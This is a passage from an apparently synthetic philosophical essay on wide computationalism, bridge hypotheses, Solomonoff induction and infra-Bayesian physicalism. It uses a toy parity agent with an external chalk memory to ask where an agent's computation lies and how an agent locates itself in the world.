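Individualists can redescribe both cases. The image on the retina also breaks down into striped patterns, so the computation could start there. The ant's calculation could happen entirely inside the ant, with a structure that happens to match the geometry outside. Gallistel himself describes studying the whole system as a prelude to explaining learning through neurons. Wilson replies that ants must also periodically correct their internal maps by checking them against surrounding objects. A wide theorist can treat these corrections as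 more computation, while an individualist needs some other kind of explanation for them.

This reply shows that the wide description is possible, but not that we need it. The ant takes information from the sun and puts nothing back, so it is natural to call the sun a source of input. The blackboard is a better example, because the person writes a symbol there and later has to read it to continue.

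Losonsky (1995), in *Embedded Systems vs. Individualism*, draws on computational models of child development and on Leslie Kaelbling's work on embedded artificial systems, which sense their surroundings and act on them. He argues that in these models the environment does more than trigger computations and supply input, because some of the operations themselves involve structures in the environment. When an infant reaches for an object, for example, the movement of the hand changes what the infant sees, which changes the next movement. Losonsky concludes that we have to break grasping down into steps that involve both internal and external structures. This is evidence against Segal's claim that people and environments never form integrated systems. But not every feedback loop is a computation, and we still need a way to tell which ones are.

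### Being coupled and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely coupled to a process without being part of it. For example, a processor's fan speeds up when the chip gets hot, and the chip fails if the fan stops, but the fan doesn't carry out any step of the calculation. In the same way, a person's constant use of a blackboard doesn't by itself make the board part of the person's thinking.

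Kersten (2016), in *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*, tries to say what more is needed. He traces the problem to Wilson's account of implementation, which requires only matching causal transitions. Under that account, the weather would count as computing, and there is no explanation of how a system can compute wrongly. Kersten replaces it with Piccinini's conditions, under which a computing system is a mechanism that manipulates medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. These conditions do not require the mechanism's parts to be inside one body, and Piccinini says in a footnote that he is neutral on the point.

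Kersten's main example is a bat that finds objects by sending out sounds and listening for the echoes. To locate an object vertically, the bat relies on folds in its ear, which alter the returning sound before the brain processes it. He argues that the sound, the ear and the brain form one mechanism, which turns patterns of sound into a representation of where things are. He makes a similar case for a blind person who builds a mental map of a room by sweeping a cane across the floor.

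The least convincing step is Kersten's claim of medium-independence, that the bat responds to the information-bearing pattern in the sound and not to sound as such. But the folds of an ear can reshape only sound, just as a mousetrap can act only on a mouse. The cane has the same problem, since it has to touch the floor.

*Wide Computation* (Kersten, 2020), a doctoral thesis, adds an experimental test for parts, taken from the philosopher Carl Craver. Something is a component of a mechanism if it is contained in the mechanism and the two are mutually manipulable, meaning that we can change what the whole does by interfering with the part, and change the part by interfering with what the whole does. For example, a biologist might damage or stimulate a part and watch the behaviour, or start the behaviour and watch the part.

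Kersten applies the test to female crickets, which find males by their song. A tube connects a female's ears and filters out sounds of the wrong pitch. He says researchers could disrupt the song, lengthen or shorten the tube, or record from the cricket's brain while she searches, but that nobody has yet done these experiments for this purpose. Only disrupting the song would manipulate anything outside the cricket, since the tube is in her body. It is hard for the song to pass the test, because her movements change the sound that reaches her ears but not what the male sings.

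The test also helps Kersten answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Rupert, who accepts that thinking depends heavily on outside objects but argues that it is simpler to treat them as aids to a process in the head. Kersten replies that simplicity favours the internal explanation only if both explanations are equally good, and they will not be if experiments show that the mechanism has outside parts. Adams and Aizawa worry that brains, canes and notebooks have too little in common for one science to cover them. Kersten answers that a computational description can apply to all of them because it doesn't depend on what they are made of.

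### A parity agent that writes on a wall

Suppose somebody replaces the parity agent's capacitor with a camera aimed at a spot on a wall and an arm with chalk and a cloth. A chalk mark on the spot is state 1 and a bare spot is state 0. At each tick, the circuit reads the spot, XORs the reading with the percept, sends the result to the motor, and draws or erases the mark so that the spot shows the new state. If the spot starts bare and the lamp is on, on, off, on, the circuit sends 1, 0, 0, 1 to the motor, and the spot ends up marked.

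| Tick | Spot before | Percept | Result (sent to the motor) | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare | 1 | 1 | draws the mark |
| 2 | marked | 1 | 0 | rubs it out |
| 3 | bare | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 4 | bare | 1 | 1 | draws the mark |

The actions are 1, 0, 0, 1, as before. We can apply Craver's test to the mark, taking the mechanism's activity to be updating the parity with each bit on the percept line. Rubbing out the mark between ticks changes later actions, and putting a 1 on the percept line changes the mark, so the mark passes the test in both directions.

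The lamp fails the test because the agent only reads it. Switching the lamp on changes the agent's state, but putting a 1 on the percept line by hand does not light the lamp. A printer that logs each state fails because the agent only writes to it. The agent's activity changes the printout, but altering the printout changes nothing in the agent. A mark that the agent both reads and rewrites passes the test.

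The fan is a harder case, because a processor and its fan affect each other. The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky argue more generally that experiments of this kind can give the same results whether something is part of the mechanism or only causally connected to it. Kersten responds by combining the test with his other conditions, so that a part of a *computing* mechanism must also be a vehicle that the mechanism manipulates according to its rule. This excludes the fan, since its speed is not a value the rule uses. The mark still qualifies, because the rule takes the old state and replaces it with a new one.

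But the result depends on how we describe the activity. If we say that the mechanism tracks how often the *lamp* has been on, the ordinary way to start it is to switch the lamp, so the lamp seems to pass too. Kersten accepts that how we describe what a mechanism does partly determines what counts as part of it. This choice is much like the choice of boundary that Chalmers's definition left open.

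### Taking the copy away from the wall

Now suppose that a technician duplicates the circuit, camera and arm and puts the duplicate on a bench that faces nothing. The camera reports 0 at every tick, because it never sees a mark. XOR with 0 leaves a bit unchanged, so the copy just repeats each percept. If the percept line carries 1, 1, 0, 1, the copy's actions are 1, 1, 0, 1, instead of 1, 0, 0, 1. (If the camera reported 1 whenever it saw no wall, the copy would reverse every percept.)

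The table compares this with losing the light sensor. The last column shows what would happen if someone put the usual bits on the percept line by hand.

| What the copy has | Rule from percepts to actions | Actions for 1, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, wall and light sensor | parity | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Circuit and wall, no light sensor | parity | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Circuit and light sensor, no wall | repeat the percept | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
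| Circuit alone | repeat the percept | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

A copy without its sensor would still respond to any percepts that arrived, but a copy without its wall has lost its memory. It does the same thing after the percepts 1, 1 as after 0, 1, whereas the original does different things, so no sequence of percepts would make the copy track parity. A punched tape was enough to take the fed agent through the right states, but it would not help this copy.

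A narrow theorist can correctly say that the circuit still implements an XOR gate with two inputs, one from the percept line and one from the camera. Chalmers made the same move for the paralysed person when he counted a signal that never varies as an input. Counted this way, the cut-off agent's circuit still implemented the whole parity rule because it stored the state on its own capacitor, but here the circuit implements only a gate with no memory.

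Giving the copy a different wall would restore the rule but not necessarily the state. If the agent's own wall shows a mark and the new one is bare, the copy's count will differ from the agent's from then on, even if both receive identical percepts. A different circuit of the same type, placed in front of the original wall, would continue the count correctly, just as a person can finish a multiplication that somebody else left half done on paper.

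### Egan's case for a narrow description

*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) defends a narrow view that still gives the environment an important role in psychology. Egan rejects a common externalist argument, denying that states must be defined by the environment just because they explain abilities that involve it, such as seeing how far away something is. On her view, a computational theory describes a device by the mathematical function it computes and how it computes it. Researchers then interpret the device's states by what they represent in its normal setting, to explain how the calculation amounts to seeing.

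For example, a part of the visual system might calculate depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. In a world where light travelled along bent paths, it would do the same calculation, but the result would no longer be the depth of anything. Egan concludes that the environment determines what the result represents but does not affect which function that part of the visual system computes.

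Egan goes further with an imaginary device called the visex, which calculates depth in one creature's visual system. Another creature has a physically identical part, the audex, in its hearing system. If someone swapped the two parts, both creatures would carry on as before, and Egan holds that the visex and the audex are the same kind of computational device. She writes that the rest of the body is "just so much environment". She thinks real brains have similar devices, since David Marr's theory of vision includes an early filter that smooths the image, and each of the senses probably has a device that does the same calculation.

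Her general argument for narrow descriptions is that they apply to more cases. Someone who defines the filter as a visual device misses what it shares with a filter in the ear. Other things being equal, scientists should therefore prefer the narrower definition and list the features of the setting separately, as a physicist separates the mass of a falling object from the wind.

Egan's argument supports treating the circuit as the same XOR gate wherever it is, but it doesn't rule out a larger system that includes the wall. She argues mainly about what makes a computational state the state it is, which she distinguishes from where the state is. An exact duplicate of the whole system of circuit, camera, arm and wall would follow the parity rule in any room. That system's computation is narrow in Egan's sense, because it doesn't depend on anything outside the system, and wide in Wilson's, because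 part of it lies outside the circuit. Egan also says that the organism's boundary has no special importance in computational psychology, which makes it harder to use her view to exclude the wall from the system.

Her preference for generality is also less useful to an agent that wants to find itself. "XOR gate" applies to a huge number of circuits, many of which have nothing to do with parity. A scientist may welcome that generality, but an agent that identified itself by such a description would count parts of adding machines as copies of itself.

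### Copies that keep every internal part

Whether a copy with all its internal parts runs the agent's computation therefore depends on where the agent keeps its state. The original parity agent keeps it on a capacitor. On Wilson's generous criterion, the lamp could count as the first stage of the agent's computation, which the cut-off copy would lack, but the copy would still have the complete parity rule from the percept line onwards. Craver's test gives little reason to count the lamp as a component unless the activity under study is already defined as tracking the lamp. Losing a sensor weakens the case that the copy runs the computation much less than losing the wall does.

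Even a perfect copy of everything inside the agent that writes on the wall is not enough to reproduce its computation. Without the wall, a simulation of the circuit would just repeat its percepts. A simulation that also included the wall would run the parity rule as well as the original, with the mark stored in a memory cell.

The agent may not know whether its memory is a capacitor or a chalk mark on the wall. As long as nobody touches the wall, the two versions of the agent receive the same percepts and produce the same actions. To learn whether a copy of its circuit would have its memory, the agent needs a hardware bridge that covers its state as well as its percepts. But the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 fits a bridge to a capacitor and a bridge to a chalk mark equally well.

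## Is it enough for a bridge hypothesis to reproduce the percept stream?

When several bridge hypotheses fit an agent's percepts equally well, the agent needs a way to choose among them. Solomonoff induction, a precise rule that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives the most weight to the hypothesis that takes the fewest symbols to write down. The weight depends only on a hypothesis's length and whether it reproduces the percepts.

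### Programs that print percepts

A hypothesis is any program, written in a fixed programming language, that prints a sequence of bits. Programs are themselves strings of 0s and 1s, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n. No program may be the opening part of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Whenever a percept arrives, the inductor discards every program that printed something else and predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs.

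Suppose there are only three programs. One is 5 bits long and prints 1s forever, one is 10 bits long and repeats 1, 1, 0, and one is 12 bits long and prints 1, 1, 0, 1 followed by endless 0s. After the percepts 1, 1, all three programs still fit, and the shortest has most of the weight, so the inductor gives another 1 a probability of about 96%. The third percept is 0, which eliminates the shortest program. The fourth is 1, which fits both of the others. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the inductor gives a 1 an 80% probability of coming next.

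The full method uses every possible program, and no computer could carry it out. It serves as an ideal instead. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the problem that it solves as a scoring rule. A predictor faces each program in turn and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that the program then printed:

score = Σ (over programs M) 2^-length(M) × Σ (over ticks t) log(probability given to M's bit at t).

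Short programs count for more in the total, so a good predictor must first predict simple worlds well. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method's predictions converge on the true probabilities for any source a computer could simulate.

### A physics and a place to read it

This definition doesn't mention lamps or wires, but a good way to print a long percept stream is to simulate a world and print the contents of one place in it. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, divides such a program into a complete physics, a function that gives the observations at any region of space and time, and a pointer to one region. The function and the pointer form a reading rule, which is a bridge hypothesis written as code. For the coupled parity agent, the rule could be "go to this wire and, at each tick, print 1 if the voltage is high".

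If the physics takes p bits and the reading rule takes r bits, the program's weight is 2^-(p + r), or 2^-p × 2^-r. The reading rule must specify which wire to read, which takes about 10 bits if the world contains 1,024 similar wires and about 20 if it contains a million. Listing four bits takes a shorter program than describing any physics, so we should think of 1, 1, 0, 1 as a short stretch of a very long stream.

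The post concedes that the shortest program might not divide so neatly into parts, because good compression can mix them together. The complexity penalty on the rule also raises a worry that Bensinger mentions in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, that we might penalise one kind of hypothesis too heavily relative to the other. Solomonoff induction penalises a bit of physics and a bit of bridge equally. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge is probably longer than the laws of physics, though much shorter than a full description of the state of the universe. They point out that we favour short programs because we expect the world to follow simple laws, yet the inductor has to learn something that is not simple at all.

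### The printed log

Suppose one simulated world contains the coupled agent, the other four versions, the fed agent's tape, and a sheet of paper printed with 1, 1, 0, 1 in a filing cabinet. A reading rule can point to any of them.

| Where the rule points | How it reads the place | Result | Does the parity rule run there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled agent's percept line | high voltage is 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes |
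| Cut-off agent's percept line | high voltage is 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| Fed agent's percept line | high voltage is 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| The tape by itself | a hole is 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no |
| Replayed agent's state bit | 1 if the state has just changed | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no |
| Simulated agent's percept cell | looks up the cell | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| Printed log | reads the digits | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no |

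The replayed agent uses no percepts, but its states changed at ticks 1, 2 and 4, so a rule that compares each state with the previous one recovers the percept stream. The replayed agent therefore passes and the cut-off agent fails, whereas under Chalmers's strong conditionals the replayed agent failed and the cut-off agent passed. The cut-off agent fails here only because its bits don't match the stream, and they would have matched if the lamp had stayed dark.

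Among the places that match, the inductor gives more weight to those with shorter rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule for the coupled agent's percept line takes 40 bits, the rule for the tape takes 38, and the rule for the log takes 35, because the log already consists of digits and its rule needn't include a voltage threshold. Their weights would be in the ratio 1 : 4 : 32. If these were the only candidates, the log would get about 86% of the weight and the agent's own percept line about 3%.

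More percepts can separate two bridge hypotheses if the hypotheses point to places that hold different bits. If the tape has a hole in its fifth position and the lamp is off at the fifth tick, the hypothesis that points to the tape is ruled out. But if a printer attached to the light sensor records each bit as it arrives, the printout matches the percept line at every tick, and no amount of ordinary data can separate the hypotheses that point to them. The printout would match even if somebody had removed the agent's circuit, so a world that contains a lamp, a sensor and a printer, but no agent, remains among the inductor's hypotheses. In Oesterheld's example of the five possible worlds, the agent rules out the worlds that don't contain it, but Solomonoff induction has no step that does this.

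Penalizing longer rules does solve one problem in the theory of implementation. Putnam counted a rock as running an automaton by choosing a convenient mapping, and a reading rule could similarly turn the cut-off agent's 0s into 1, 1, 0, 1 by listing the ticks at which to flip the reading. For an irregular stream, that list grows by about a bit per tick. After a thousand ticks, the rule is about a thousand bits longer than one that points to a working sensor, so its weight is about 2^1000 times smaller. A rule that reads the log avoids this penalty because the pattern is already on the paper and the rule doesn't have to supply it.

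Kosoy and Appel give a more extreme example. They argue that, before seeing any data, such an agent finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, since a rule for reading percepts from dust is about as hard to specify as a rule for reading them from a computer. Theories of its own origin don't help it either. People favour evolution partly because it explains why there are people, and they then use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. An agent whose hypotheses only have to reproduce its percepts takes its own existence for granted, so such a theory has nothing to explain.

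### What the action line adds

Hutter extended Solomonoff's scheme to agents that act. In his version, a hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints its percepts. If the program simulates a world, it also needs a writing rule that specifies where in that world the actions go, such as a motor line.

Requiring a bridge hypothesis to account for the effects of actions excludes some places where the percept stream appears. If the motor works the lamp's switch, the agent's percepts depend on its actions, but an old printed log gives the same next digit whatever the agent does. The fed agent's motor line is disconnected, so its output can't alter the tape either. In the parity agent's ordinary setting, however, the motor has no effect on the lamp, so a program can ignore the actions and still predict the percepts correctly.

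Even when an agent's actions matter, it may never find out. Bensinger describes an agent called Alice who assigns a probability of 25% to each of four hypotheses about her environment: it always sends 0, it always sends 1, it repeats her last bit, or it sends the opposite. She sends a 1 and receives a 1, which leaves "always 1" and "repeats" at 50% each. If all she wants is to receive 1s, she will keep sending 1s and never learn whether her actions make any difference.

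The writing rule also doesn't require anything in the simulated world to produce the actions, because the program receives them as inputs from outside. A sensor line and a motor line with an empty box between them would therefore satisfy both the reading rule and the writing rule. The two rules could even apply to different machines, with one reading the printout in an office and the other driving a motor in the next building.

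Soares describes a game that shows why the computation between an agent's percepts and its actions matters. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one with an easy action, P, or all ten with an action X, but finding X means reversing a hash, a scrambling function that takes an enormous amount of computation to undo. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, so the reward depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does. Soares points out that no environment in Hutter's scheme can represent this game, because an environment there receives only the agent's actions.

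More broadly, he complains that Solomonoff's problem tests a predictor against every computable environment, although almost none of them contain the predictor. One could restrict the test to environments that "embed" the agent's algorithm, but he says nobody has managed to define embedding. To define it, we would again have to say what counts as implementing an algorithm.

A Solomonoff inductor could not satisfy such a restriction anyway, because it is uncomputable and so no computable world contains it. Limiting the inductor to programs of a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn does not help. Running all of those programs takes the inductor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps, and the inductor does not consider such worlds. Soares remarks that such an inductor would assign a probability of zero to its own existence.

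### After the anvil

The reading rule partly answers Bensinger's complaint that Hutter's model has only one fixed bridge, since the rule is also a bridge and the inductor learns it from data. A program can simulate a world with a sensor in it, and can even predict what an anvil would do to the sensor. But the program's output is still a stream of percepts that reaches an agent outside the simulation.

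If the reading rule is "print 1 if the voltage is high" and the anvil has crushed the wire, the program prints 0s. The inductor has therefore predicted that it will go on perceiving, with only 0s as input. Bensinger considers allowing programs that stop printing, but he argues that an instruction to stop takes extra bits, while everything the agent has seen fits equally well with a program that goes on. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the odds against stopping are about a million to one, and they can't improve before the anvil falls.

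Some defenders of Hutter's model see no problem here. They argue that an endless run of black frames with the lowest possible reward is equivalent to death for choosing actions, since the agent will avoid both. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, V_V similarly argues that such an agent can treat its destruction as a state in which it can no longer gain reward. Bensinger agrees that this may work for death, but replies that an agent needs to know much more about the physical conditions of its thinking than when that thinking will end.

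V_V also argues that a clever enough learner will include a model of itself in its picture of the world if that improves its predictions, just as people start out as intuitive dualists but learn that drugs and injuries affect their thinking. The comparison is fair but limited, because people learned this largely by watching what happened to others. They had to assume that what was true of other brains was true of their own, and that assumption is a bridge hypothesis linking their own percepts to a certain kind of hardware.

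### A towel over the camera

Kosoy and Appel raise a different problem, that some events are simple to describe as percepts but complicated to describe as physics. Their example is a camera that goes completely black because somebody threw a towel over it.

Suppose one program simulates the parity agent's lamp correctly, and a second is identical except for an added 25-bit clause: "once the last twenty percepts have all been 0, print 1s from then on". The second program has about one thirty-millionth of the weight of the first. But the two programs agree until the lamp has been dark for twenty ticks in a row, so a million ticks of ordinary flickering don't reduce the second program's share. Many other programs have clauses with the same trigger but different sequels, and their weights add up.

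In the language of physics, the corresponding exception would have to describe a piece of cloth, a lens and their positions. That would take far more bits, and there would be no reason to single out this cloth. As Kosoy and Appel put it, "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics." The inductor is too uncertain about what happens after a towel covers the camera, because that event is striking from the agent's point of view but ordinary in the world.

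The size of the effect depends on the programming language and the length of the trigger, and a 25-bit clause would rarely change a decision. Trying the towel once also removes the clauses that predicted something strange straight afterwards. But the agent would need a separate trial for each simple pattern in its percepts, such as an all-white picture or a strict alternation of light and dark. For the parity agent, the simplest of these patterns is a long run of 0s, which is also what its line would carry if somebody clamped it. The doubts are therefore largest about clamping the line, which would turn the agent into the cut-off one.

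### Is a computation expensive to point to?

If shorter reading rules are better, the inductor may give more weight to rules that mention physical quantities than to rules that mention computations. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* reconstructs a five-premise argument to this effect from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper. The argument is against the view that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations it runs.

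1. If Solomonoff induction would believe something, so should we.
2. Our model of the world should consist of a physics, a bridge from places to experiences, and a pointer to our own place.
3. Bridges that refer to computations are more complex than bridges that refer to physical phenomena, such as patterns in the electromagnetic field.
4. Physical bridges fit our experience at least as well.
5. The right theory of consciousness is the right theory of such bridges.

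We should therefore prefer a physical theory of consciousness. This conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. To read a program off a computer, a bridge has to interpret voltages as logic gates, gates as machine code, and machine code as whatever language the programmer used, and each layer makes the bridge longer. For example, the simulated parity agent's percept may be a bit that moves around in memory, so a rule that finds it has to track where the computer stores it, whereas the coupled agent's percept is just a voltage on a wire. The inductor would penalize the simulated agent's bridge more, even though both agents run the parity rule.

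The post's author doubts the conclusion and suspects that there is a simple, general test for whether a physical system runs a given computation. With such a test, a bridge would not need to spell out the layers. But the author admits that nobody has found one, and that the correct definition might not be computable, in which case no program could contain it. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is an attempt at such a test. Even a short test might be longer than a rule that reads off a physical quantity.

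One reply to the post reverses the argument by imagining someone who keeps moving between kinds of hardware while the program that runs them stays the same. A physical bridge would need a new clause for each kind of hardware, while a computational bridge would need only the program and a way of finding it. The post's author is inclined to agree, but says a physicalist would expect the person's experience to change with the hardware, or would say the person was wrong to think it hadn't. Another commenter objects that a bridge is part of our description of the world, not part of the world, so its length is no evidence about what consciousness is.

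That last objection is weaker for an agent looking for itself, because the agent needs a description it can use. A more important point here, from a footnote to the post, is that an agent's own percepts settle whether a high voltage should count as 1 or 0 in its own case, because the agent has already encoded its experience as bits, but they don't settle this for any other system. The parity agent could therefore know that its own circuit computes XOR but have no evidence about whether to describe an identical circuit across the room as XOR or XNOR.

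### A limited number of mistakes

The best defence of Solomonoff induction is that it will learn a good reading rule if there is one. Suppose some program L bits long prints the agent's percepts correctly forever. The program keeps its initial weight of 2^-L, so the probability that the inductor gives to the percepts so far can't fall below 2^-L. That probability at least halves each time the inductor gives a probability of one half or less to the bit that arrives, so this can happen at most L times.

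Making a reading rule a thousand bits longer therefore adds at most a thousand mistakes. A camera supplies that many bits in a fraction of a second, so the extra mistakes from having to specify a location seem trivial. Bensinger hoped for something like this in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* He wrote that a robust inductor might need only a quick update to correct a mistaken bridge, though he called the matter a dangling thread. He also worried that a framework suited to one kind of brain would fail once the agent extended its visual cortex onto new hardware. The inductor would then have to learn again and make new mistakes.

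Kosoy and Appel answer that the limit on mistakes is less reassuring for learners that could exist. For one standard learning method, the best-known guarantee lets the time needed to reach a given performance grow with the square of the initial uncertainty. The time can grow even faster when the agent has to act to learn. In a game where the agent must guess a password of n digits, each extra digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the description of the game but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten. They add that the inductor quickly eliminates hopeless hypotheses but may take a long time to separate the few good ones that remain, because these rarely disagree, and their disagreements could be important.

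The limit also applies only to mistakes about percepts. The rule that points to the printer's log makes none, so the guarantee doesn't eliminate it. An agent that gave this rule a probability of 86% would be equally confident that jamming the printer would interrupt its percepts, and it might guard the printer more carefully than its own sensor. It could correct this by jamming the printer once and noticing that the percepts kept coming. But testing in the same way whether its percepts depend on its own circuit would require destroying the circuit, which would leave nothing that could learn from the result.

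## Can a physical hypothesis be tested for whether it runs the agent's program?

Solomonoff induction can favor a hypothesis that reads the agent's percepts from a printed log over one that reads them from the agent itself. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) avoids this by using hypotheses that describe the world without reference to any agent's point of view. The agent then checks whether its own program runs in that world, and on which inputs. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes the agent as searching the universe for places where its source code is running. It should expect to observe whatever inputs the code receives there.

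Such a search needs a way to tell whether a world runs a program. By Chalmers's criterion, a system runs a program if its parts would follow the program's rule in every circumstance. Kosoy and Appel ask instead whether the state of the world depends on what the program outputs.

### Beliefs about programs and physics together

A hypothesis in this theory covers two sets of possibilities. The set Φ contains the possible states of the physical world, which may be whole histories of a universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. The set Γ contains the possible ways to assign an output to every program, such as 63 to the program that multiplies 7 by 9. Most of these assignments contain errors, but an agent that can't run every program doesn't know which one is right.

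The hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, an agent may not know what a program on its computer will output but may be sure that the screen will show a 1 if the output is 1 and a 0 if it is 0.

Θ is a set of probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses such sets when an agent has no basis for choosing one probability over another (Knightian uncertainty). The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. The sets also contain distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some of the operations below discard probability.

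### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes Θ and adds a third item, α, the set of members of Γ that the physical state leaves open. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the physical state reveals that output and the program is realized. If instead 7 × 9 is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, nothing in the world depends on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a post by Ogren, points out that nobody could then ever have typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

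A state can also reveal something about the outputs of two programs without revealing either output. If a lamp lights only when two programs give the same output, a lit lamp shows that the outputs match, but not whether both are 0 or both are 1.

The transform of Θ is also a set of distributions. Each one assigns probabilities to triples (y, α, x), where y is the member of Γ that gives the true outputs, α is the set left open and x is the physical state. A distribution θ belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions.

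1. It gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, we replace y with s(y) in each triple, discard the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

In symbols, the second condition is

pr(χ((s × id) θ)) ∈ Θ, for every s: Γ → Γ,

where χ discards the inconsistent triples and pr drops α.

The first condition is that the world never rules out the programs' true outputs. The second is that if the physical state leaves several outputs open, we should be able to swap the true output for any of the others, keep the world exactly as it is, and still have a combination that is possible under the hypothesis. If we claim that the state leaves open more than it does, some swap will produce a combination that the hypothesis excludes. Kosoy and Appel say that this intuition did not lead them to the definition,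 and that most of the definition's justification comes from its mathematical properties.

### One program and two physical states

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the world is in state A or state B. The agent assigns no probability to the output, but its hypothesis gives the probability of each state given each output.

| Physical state | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Most that can leave the output open |
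|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose the true output is 0. If the state never revealed the output, we could change the output to 1 without changing the states. A would then have a probability of 0.7 with an output of 1, but the hypothesis allows it only 0.3. So at most 0.3 of the probability on A can belong to cases in which the state leaves the output open. The limit for B is also 0.3, which is all the probability B has when the output is 0. The remaining 0.4, all of it on A, must belong to cases in which the state reveals that the output is 0. The second condition discards these cases when we change the output to 1, so they don't break the 0.3 limit on A.

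The program is therefore unrealized with a probability of at most 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program like this one, the limit is always 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the differences between them:

(|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) / 2 = 0.4.

We can also think of the world's state as having a 0.6 probability of being set to A or B by a fair coin toss, regardless of the program, and a 0.4 probability of being copied from the program's output, with A for 0 and B for 1. An output of 0 then leads to A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, as in the table. The program might not run at all if the two distributions were identical, and it would certainly run if they had no states in common.

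### How an agent finds itself

An agent can apply this test to its own program, G, which takes a history (a finite record of the agent's actions and observations so far) and returns the next action. To do this, the agent has to know its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique called quining.

Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "lift the left hand", and then that it outputs "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis implies that the physical world would look different in the two cases, then under that hypothesis the world runs the agent's program on a red room, so the agent should expect to see one. In the parity example, a world contains an agent that has received 1, 1, 0 if the world's state depends on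 what G outputs for 1, 1, 0.

The test treats a percept as just part of a program's input and doesn't refer to sensors, percept lines or motors. The hypothesis therefore needs no reading rule to locate the percepts in the world, and incurs no penalty for the length of one. But the program's output must leave some trace in the physical state. If a machine performed the steps of G and the result made no difference to anything, not even a voltage, G would not have to count as running there.

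This also gives the agent a way to deal with worlds that don't contain it. If a world runs G on no input, the agent's choices make no difference there, so the hypothesis doesn't affect what it chooses. The agent in Oesterheld's example gave such worlds a probability of zero, but here the agent can keep them among its hypotheses and ignore them when choosing. Kosoy and Appel add that hypotheses with a very large number of copies also tend to lose their influence, because if every possible history happens somewhere, it hardly matters what the agent does.

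They also check that the theory gives the usual answers in the standard setting, where agent and environment are separate. If nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't occur, the realized histories are exactly those that do. Each policy (what the agent would do after each history) then has the same expected loss (how bad the outcome is) as before. The answers can differ if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent in situations it never otherwise meets. A selfish agent then has to count those simulated histories among its own experiences.

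### Real histories and fake memories

Not every run of G should affect the agent's choices in the same way. Suppose the parity agent also keeps a log of its percepts and actions, and a technician builds a duplicate that runs G on an invented log of a hundred ticks of lamplight.

One way to evaluate a policy is to suppose that G follows it on every input, including invented ones. Kosoy and Appel reject this because an agent responsible for copies with fake memories could not learn. If the lamp is on throughout the agent's log, the agent may be in a world where the lamp is always on, or in one where the lamp is off and somebody faked the log. A longer log would not help, because somebody could have faked that too.

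They therefore hold the agent to its policy only on real histories. A history is real if it meets two conditions.

- At every earlier point in the history, the world runs G on the record up to that point, and G's output is the action that the history records.
- The history fits a working computer. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent can run programs on a computer and see the results, so a history in which the computer reports a wrong result doesn't count.

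The agent treats the actions of a duplicate with fake memories as outside events that it doesn't control. The first condition also excludes memories of actions the agent would not have taken. If the technician's log shows that the parity agent started in state 0, received a 1 and output a 0, the history is not real, because G outputs 1 in that case.

Kosoy tells Filan that this continuity is logical, not physical. Someone who goes under a general anaesthetic and wakes up with the same memories has a continuous history, because nothing has come between one observation and the next in the sequence. The definition also allows the earlier steps to have happened in a different body. If a technician loads a new circuit with the coupled agent's genuine log, the new circuit continues a real history, because the coupled agent has already run all the earlier steps. An invented log can also become a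 real history if somebody runs the agent through every step of it in a simulation. Kosoy and Appel do not discuss these two cases, but both conclusions follow from their definition.

They call the definition tentative and so far have one result supporting it, which shows that the agent's responsibility depends only on what its policy does after histories that could arise under that policy. They have not proved that their agents learn well. Kosoy expects that if an agent can find out which world it is in through a harmless experiment, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

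### The five versions again

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss unplugged copies either, so the verdicts below are derived from their definitions. The derivations assume that each version is the only one in its world, and that the hypothesis about each world includes voltages and charges and specifies how they would differ if G's outputs differed. The table lists only the percepts in each history, since the rule determines the actions.

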